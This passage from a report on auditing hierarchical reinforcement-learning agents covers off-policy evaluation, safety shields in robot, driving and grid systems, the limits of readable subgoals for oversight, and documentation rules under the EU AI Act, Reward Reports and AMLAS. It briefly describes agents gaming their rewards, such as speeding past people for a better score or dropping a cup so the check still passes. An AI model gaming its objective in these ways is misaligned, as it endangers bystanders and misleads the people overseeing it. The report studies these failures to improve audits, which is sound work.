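After a change to the goal map, horizon, observations or rewards, the auditor should repeat every test that depends on the changed part. After retraining with the same settings, the auditor should test the final agent again. Shared parts need particular attention. *Solving Multi-Entity Robotic Problems Using Permutation Invariant Neural Networks* (2024) describes one fixed walking policy that serves robots in box packing, soccer and navigation, so a change to that policy would affect all three. If only the high-level policy changes, the auditor can reuse the low-level tests, provided the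 new policy's commands stay within the range already tested.

### When retraining or logs are unavailable

An auditor who can't retrain the agent can still calculate what its rewards favour. Calculating the −6 and −20 for the tray robot required only the goal map, the reward formula and two imagined routes. If the auditor can run the trained agent in a simulator, they can also move people into its path, delay its subgoals or change the horizon during the run. These tests can find dangerous behaviour in the agent, but they can't show whether a different design would have avoided it.

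Without search logs, an auditor cannot know how many versions the developers rejected or why. The missing logs do not make tests of the final agent less valid. The auditor should record the missing choices as "not reported" and require new tests before any retrained version goes into use.

Records from a different system can also help an operator predict how a new hierarchical agent would perform before letting it move. These might be years of recorded trips by human drivers or an older controller. Estimating one policy's return from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation.

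The usual auditing methods assume that the policy chooses its action from the current state alone, but a hierarchical agent's action also depends on which option is running. Treating the agent as if it chose a new option at every step can produce a very different policy. Suppose a robot has six steps to move 3 metres to either side of a person, at half a metre per step, and its high-level policy picks left or right with equal probability. The robot always succeeds if it keeps to its first choice, but if it chooses again at every step, it succeeds only when all six choices agree, a probability of about 3%. More data wouldn't correct this error, because the audit would still be evaluating the wrong policy.

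Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, solve this by estimating a value for every pair of a state and an option. A recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ gives a training target for each option $o$:

$$y_o = r + \gamma\, U(s', o)$$

Here $U(s', o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running, as in the options framework. The log doesn't need to include which option was running, or whether the system that produced it had any options. One version of the method gives more weight to recorded actions that the option would have been likely to take. The other learns the value of each action separately and averages those values over the actions the option would take.

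The shortcut had a mean squared error of 13.2 on data from a flat agent in a large ant maze, compared with 0.32 for the weighted version and 0.89 for the averaging version. An earlier method for hierarchical policies couldn't use this data because it needs option labels. On labelled data from a hierarchical agent, that method had an error of 79.2, compared with 1.5 and 0.8 for the new versions, which ignored the labels. But on a large button-pressing puzzle with hierarchical data, the weighted version had a higher error than the shortcut, while the averaging version had a much lower one. Deng and Hanna recommend the averaging version when the data source is hierarchical or unknown.

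An auditor could adapt a method that estimates returns from recorded data by replacing the reward with a safety signal, such as 1 for every step within a metre of a person. The method would then estimate the expected discounted number of such steps. It requires a finite list of options with known sub-policies and termination rules, so it doesn't yet cover an agent like HIRO. The data must also include the kinds of action that each option would take. If the recorded drivers always slowed down near people, their trips provide very little evidence about passing someone at 2 metres per second.

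### Robots, cars and power grids

Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, tested a hierarchical agent in public. Their wheeled four-legged robot made practice deliveries in Zurich and Seville, including 8.3 kilometres of missions in one district of Zurich at an average of 1.68 metres per second. The high-level policy sends target velocities ten times a second, and the low-level policy commands the joints and wheels 50 times a second. At its average speed, the robot covers about 17 centimetres between high-level decisions.

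The goal space includes speed because the goals are target velocities, but the robot's distance from people depends on a camera system and a buffer. The cameras track people up to 20 metres away, and the software adds the buffer around them to the terrain map that the high-level policy receives. An audit would therefore have to cover the camera system and the width of the buffer as well as the two policies.

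Lee and colleagues report the timing of both levels, what each level observes, how they built the training environment, and the three kinds of situation in which a person had to stop the robot. One of these was when children were in its path. The researchers think the robot would most likely have avoided the children, but they stopped it for safety. This was the right decision, and it means that the missions provide no evidence about how the robot behaves around children.

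The driving agent of Abdelhamid and colleagues exists only in simulation. They disclose its manoeuvres, its safety shield and the scenarios they excluded, but their ablation can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of part of the shield. Their results show why an audit should include ordinary situations. In scenarios with a braking car ahead, their most robust agent reached its goal 94.5% of the time, while a baseline that kept its lane and speed never did. But in 50 scenarios from recorded highway traffic, the agent succeeded 82% of the time and the baseline 92%. The difference is only five scenarios, but it should worry anyone who plans to use the agent on normal roads. The other cars follow fixed paths, so these tests can't show how real drivers would react to a sudden manoeuvre.

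Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, writes that strict safety requirements still limit the use of reinforcement learning in real power systems. In Malik's simulated agent, a learned policy proposes a change to the grid. A shield then simulates the result and replaces the proposal if it would overload a line. On a small grid under normal conditions, a flat agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 of a possible 200 steps without the shield and 188 with it. Random actions with a shield kept it running for only 102, so the shield can't make up for a bad policy.

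Malik also counts how often the shield intervenes. This count is useful to report for any agent with a shield, since a high count means that safety depends more on the shield than on what the agent learned. The auditor then has to check the shield itself. Malik says that violating voltage limits can lead to blackouts, but does not list voltage limits among the shield's checks.

### Whether readable subgoals make oversight easier

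Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy could help people better oversee powerful agents. When an agent's subgoals are readable, a person can understand and correct them. Each subgoal also appears before the actions that carry it out, so there may be time to stop a bad one. The person also has fewer decisions to check, one-tenth as many when $c = 10$.

Some systems already work this way. *Physical AI* describes RT-H, a robot system that uses phrases such as "move arm forward" as a step between the task and the actions, and learns from people's corrections. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret.

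A subgoal may not show where the robot will go. In OASIS, a subgoal can be 1.35 metres away, but the robot can travel at most 0.42 metres before it gets the next one, so an observer would be wrong to take the subgoal for the robot's next stop. Training can also change what a subgoal means. If the low-level policy always stops a metre short, the high-level policy will learn to set subgoals a metre too far, and the robot can then stop in the right place even when its displayed subgoal is inside a wall.

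A subgoal written in ordinary language can still allow behavior that its wording doesn't suggest. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses such subgoals and rewards the low-level policy based on a function that tests whether the agent has respected the subgoal. If that function checks only that the cup is on the table, the agent may satisfy "put the cup on the table" by dropping it there.

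Other agents use commands that nobody can read directly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2019) lists interpretable high-level decisions among the benefits of hierarchy, but the two levels of its robot communicate through a learned vector. The paper reports that part of this vector's space controlled steering, so analysis can recover some of the meaning. In the robot that Lee and colleagues built, the commands are readable velocities, but the high-level policy bases them partly on the internal state of the low-level network, so an observer can see the commands but can't tell why the policy issued them.

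The low-level policy also has to carry out the subgoal the way the observer expects. *DHP* (2025) describes its agent as "highly interpretable and predictable" and shows examples of its subgoals and paths. The examples make the plan easy to follow, but they don't measure how well people can predict what the agent will do.

An auditor could measure whether seeing a robot's subgoals helps people predict what it will do. People would watch the first part of a recorded trip and predict whether the robot will pass within a metre of someone. Half of them would also see its subgoals. For the tray robot with x,y subgoals, this couldn't help them tell the two routes apart, because the subgoal is the doorway on both. If the subgoal were "the doorway, at least 1.2 metres from anyone", seeing it could help, provided the low-level policy reliably kept that distance.

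## Documentation and assurance rules that reach these choices

An auditor's work is much easier if the developer has already recorded the goal space, horizon, option count and search history, but few developers have to. The EU AI Act, Reward Reports and the safety-case method AMLAS all cover most of these choices in general terms, but none names any of them specifically. Only the AI Act is binding law, and its documentation duties don't apply yet.

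### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include many whose failure could injure people. A company that sells one must prepare technical documentation, and *Annex IV* of the Act lists the minimum contents.

Point 2(b) is the most relevant because it requires the company to describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system "is designed to optimise for", and "the relevance of the different parameters".

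On a fair reading, this covers the goal space. The tray robot's low-level policy optimises distance in x and y, so a developer who writes only that the robot delivers trays quickly has described the task reward and left out the intrinsic reward. The horizon and the option count are less clearly covered, because the developer decides which design choices are "key" and the annex doesn't define "parameters", which could mean settings such as $c$ or the weights of a neural network.

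The search history is the easiest part to leave out. The company must describe its development steps and the computing resources it used, and supply test logs that the responsible people have dated and signed. It could meet these requirements by reporting the total processor hours and supplying the logs from the final tests. The total would include the time spent on the 200 tuning runs, but nobody could tell how many configurations failed or why.

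The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include safety components in the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for products that already fall under certain EU product laws. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

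Robots will probably come under separate documentation rules. The same regulation removed machinery from the products to which the documentation duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission doesn't have to copy Annex IV word for word, so a robot maker can't yet be sure what the documentation will need to contain.

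Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit of a grid controller before 2 December 2027, later units of the same model are exempt too. The European Union doesn't specify whether changing a hierarchical agent's horizon or goal map counts as a significant change. A new goal map should count, because it changes which behaviours earn the agent reward.

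Technical standards will probably determine how much detail the "key design choices" require. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. The standards' late arrival was one reason for the postponement. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed. One line in a standard could require developers of hierarchical agents to record all four choices.

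### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Reward Reports, which are voluntary documents that describe what a learning system optimises and how that changes over time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper, presents them as a third kind of documentation alongside datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe trained models.

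A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, its aims, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. The maintenance section includes a changelog, in which the designers explain each update and what prompted it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other machine learning documentation.

They didn't write the template for hierarchical agents, but several of its questions suit them well:

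- If the reward has several terms, how did the designers decide on their scaling? For HIRO, a full answer would have shown how strongly the units favoured x and y.
- Can people understand the system's decisions through "meaningful intermediate quantities"? Subgoals are an obvious candidate.
- Which design elements have a surprisingly strong effect on performance? One example in the template is the normalisation of states and actions.
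- How does the system behave with different states, observations or actions? A subgoal is an action of the high-level policy, so this can include a test of the goal space.

The last question comes closest to requiring an ablation, though designers need to answer it only "if applicable".

The template also mentions the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent optimises and is easy to confuse with the subgoal horizon. With $c = 10$ and a discount of 0.99 per decision, the tray robot's developers could report an effective horizon of 1,000 steps without reporting $c$.

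Gilbert and colleagues also ask whether the designers tried other algorithms for the same goal, but not how many configurations they tried for each. Designers could therefore answer every question without revealing that they tried more configurations for some algorithms than for others.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a six-stage process for building one around a machine learning component. The version for reinforcement learning by Imrie and colleagues keeps the six stages:

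1. Set the safety requirements for the learned component, given what the whole system has to do.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can train and test for.
3. Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
4. Train the agent and keep a development log.
5. Have the separate team verify the agent.
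6. Test it inside the complete system and log any erroneous behaviour.

If the evidence at one stage is poor, the developers go back to an earlier one.

The design choices of a hierarchy would appear mainly in stages 3 and 4. The training plan can include decisions about how the agent perceives states and carries out actions. The development log records design choices in general, including the reward function. Recording the reward function makes the goal map hard to leave out, because the low-level reward can't be written down without it, but it doesn't require stating the horizon or the option count.

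The log is less certain to capture the search over configurations. Developers may train several candidates, even with different reward functions, and pass the best one on for verification. The internal test results would include the candidates that were tested, but not necessarily the configurations the developers dropped earlier.

Imrie and colleagues also identify an unsolved problem with the order of the stages. Developers design the reward function in stage 4, but it affects which states the agent explores, and therefore the data they planned for in stage 3. A goal space creates the same problem. A robot with x,y subgoals will practise reaching many places but may rarely practise driving slowly, even if the developers planned for it to do so.

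### Aviation

Aviation has strict safety rules, but its AI rules still lag behind reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to specific areas of aviation.

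Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists reinforcement learning among the technologies that a future extension should cover. EASA has started the technical groundwork with a draft concept paper, released in June 2026, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present. A record of the goal space would be most valuable for these uses, because nobody on board could correct a bad subgoal.

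### How far each instrument reaches

| Choice | AI Act, Annex IV | Reward Reports | AMLAS for reinforcement learning | EASA's first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | General wording: what the system optimises for | General wording: reward scaling, observations, actions | General wording: the reward function, which contains the goal map | Not reached |
| Subgoal horizon | General wording: key design choices | General wording: algorithmic details; the "planning horizon" is a different quantity | General wording: design choices | Not reached |
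| Option count | General wording: key design choices | General wording: actions, form of the policy | General wording: architecture | Not reached |
| Search history | General wording, in part: development steps, computing resources | General wording, in part: algorithms tried | General wording, in part: results for tested candidates | Not reached |

Reward Reports are the strictest of the four on the goal space because only they call for a description of how the system behaves under a different specification.

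### A sample entry for a goal space

This entry for the faster tray robot would satisfy the Reward Reports template on that point. A close pass means coming within a metre of a person at more than 0.5 metres per second. The test results are invented to illustrate the format.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Goal space of the delivery robot, version 3, in use since 1 March 2027 |
| Definition | $\phi(s) = (x, y)$, in metres. Subgoals lie within 10 metres of the robot, and both coordinates count equally in the low-level reward. |
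| What it omits | Heading, speed, tray tilt and distance to people |
| Who chose it, and why | The navigation team, because every delivery ends at a location. They had seen the floor plans of the test buildings. |
| Assumption | A separate constraint keeps the robot a metre away from people, so the goal space doesn't have to. |
| Known side effect | The low-level reward favours speed. In one test layout, driving straight past a person earns −6 and a slow detour earns −20. |
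| Alternatives tested | Ten seeds each, with the constraint off. Close passes per 1,000 trips: 61 with x,y; 38 with speed added; 9 with the smallest gap to a person added. With the full observation, the robot never learned to deliver. |
| Trade-off | The version with the gap completed 71% of deliveries, against 96% for x,y. The team kept x,y and added the constraint. |
| Test of the final agent | 3,000 simulated trips with the constraint on and up to three people in the room: no close passes, but the robot got stuck on 112 trips. |
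| Limits of the evidence | Simulation only. The simulated people walk at a constant speed and never turn back. |
| Last change | Version 2 included heading. The team removed it because it slowed training and didn't improve deliveries. |
| Next review | After any change to $\phi$, its limits or its units, and after any close pass in use |

The entry also contains the rationale, assumptions and trade-offs that Annex IV requires. Entries for the horizon and option count could use the same layout, but the search history needs a list of configurations and results.

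### Cost, secrecy and empty paperwork

Developers can reasonably object to the cost. The European Union acknowledged the burden of compliance when it postponed the high-risk duties, because missing standards had made that burden heavier than expected. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to use a simplified documentation form, which official assessors must accept. The form's design will determine whether it has room for an entry like the one above.

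Most of the sample entry takes little work, since the team already knows what it chose and why. The row on alternatives takes the most, because testing four goal spaces with ten seeds each requires 40 training runs. That effort seems reasonable for a robot that drives among people at 2 metres per second, but it would be harder to justify for one that works in a fenced-off area.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the search history than for the goal space. Competitors would learn little from knowing that a delivery robot uses x,y subgoals, but they could learn from a complete search log which ideas failed. Under the AI Act, the documentation is for authorities and official assessors, so a company doesn't have to publish it. An auditor could also read the logs inside the company and publish only the number of configurations and the reasons for rejecting them. Such access has a precedent.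 In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's.

Secrecy can also affect companies that build on each other's work. Suppose a company that sells a high-risk grid controller buys the controller's low-level policy from a supplier. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, will require the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the seller needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A seller that uses an exempt component will still have to describe how it used or modified the component, but may be unable to find out how the original programmer chose the settings.

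The hardest objection to answer is that these rules let documentation replace testing. The statement "Subgoals are x,y positions, because deliveries end at a location" is true, gives a reason and would arguably satisfy Annex IV, even if nobody had tried another goal space. A conference checklist can also be satisfied without testing the alternatives.

Safety cases offer a partial answer because they require evidence from a separate team. In the delivery-vehicle example from Imrie and colleagues, the vehicle met the requirements in the developers' trials. It also met them in the separate team's 500 random trials, with a success rate of 60.8%, and in that team's mathematical model of its behaviour, which gave 60.4%. Only the trials that started close to the obstacle revealed the problem, so a process that stopped at the first three checks would have thoroughly documented a vehicle that wasn't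 ready.

But even those targeted trials tested only one trained agent and did not compare alternative design choices. A hierarchical agent could pass every test with a goal space that nobody had varied, then behave differently after retraining. To prevent this, a regulator or customer could require results for at least one alternative to each design choice that the developer links to a safety risk.
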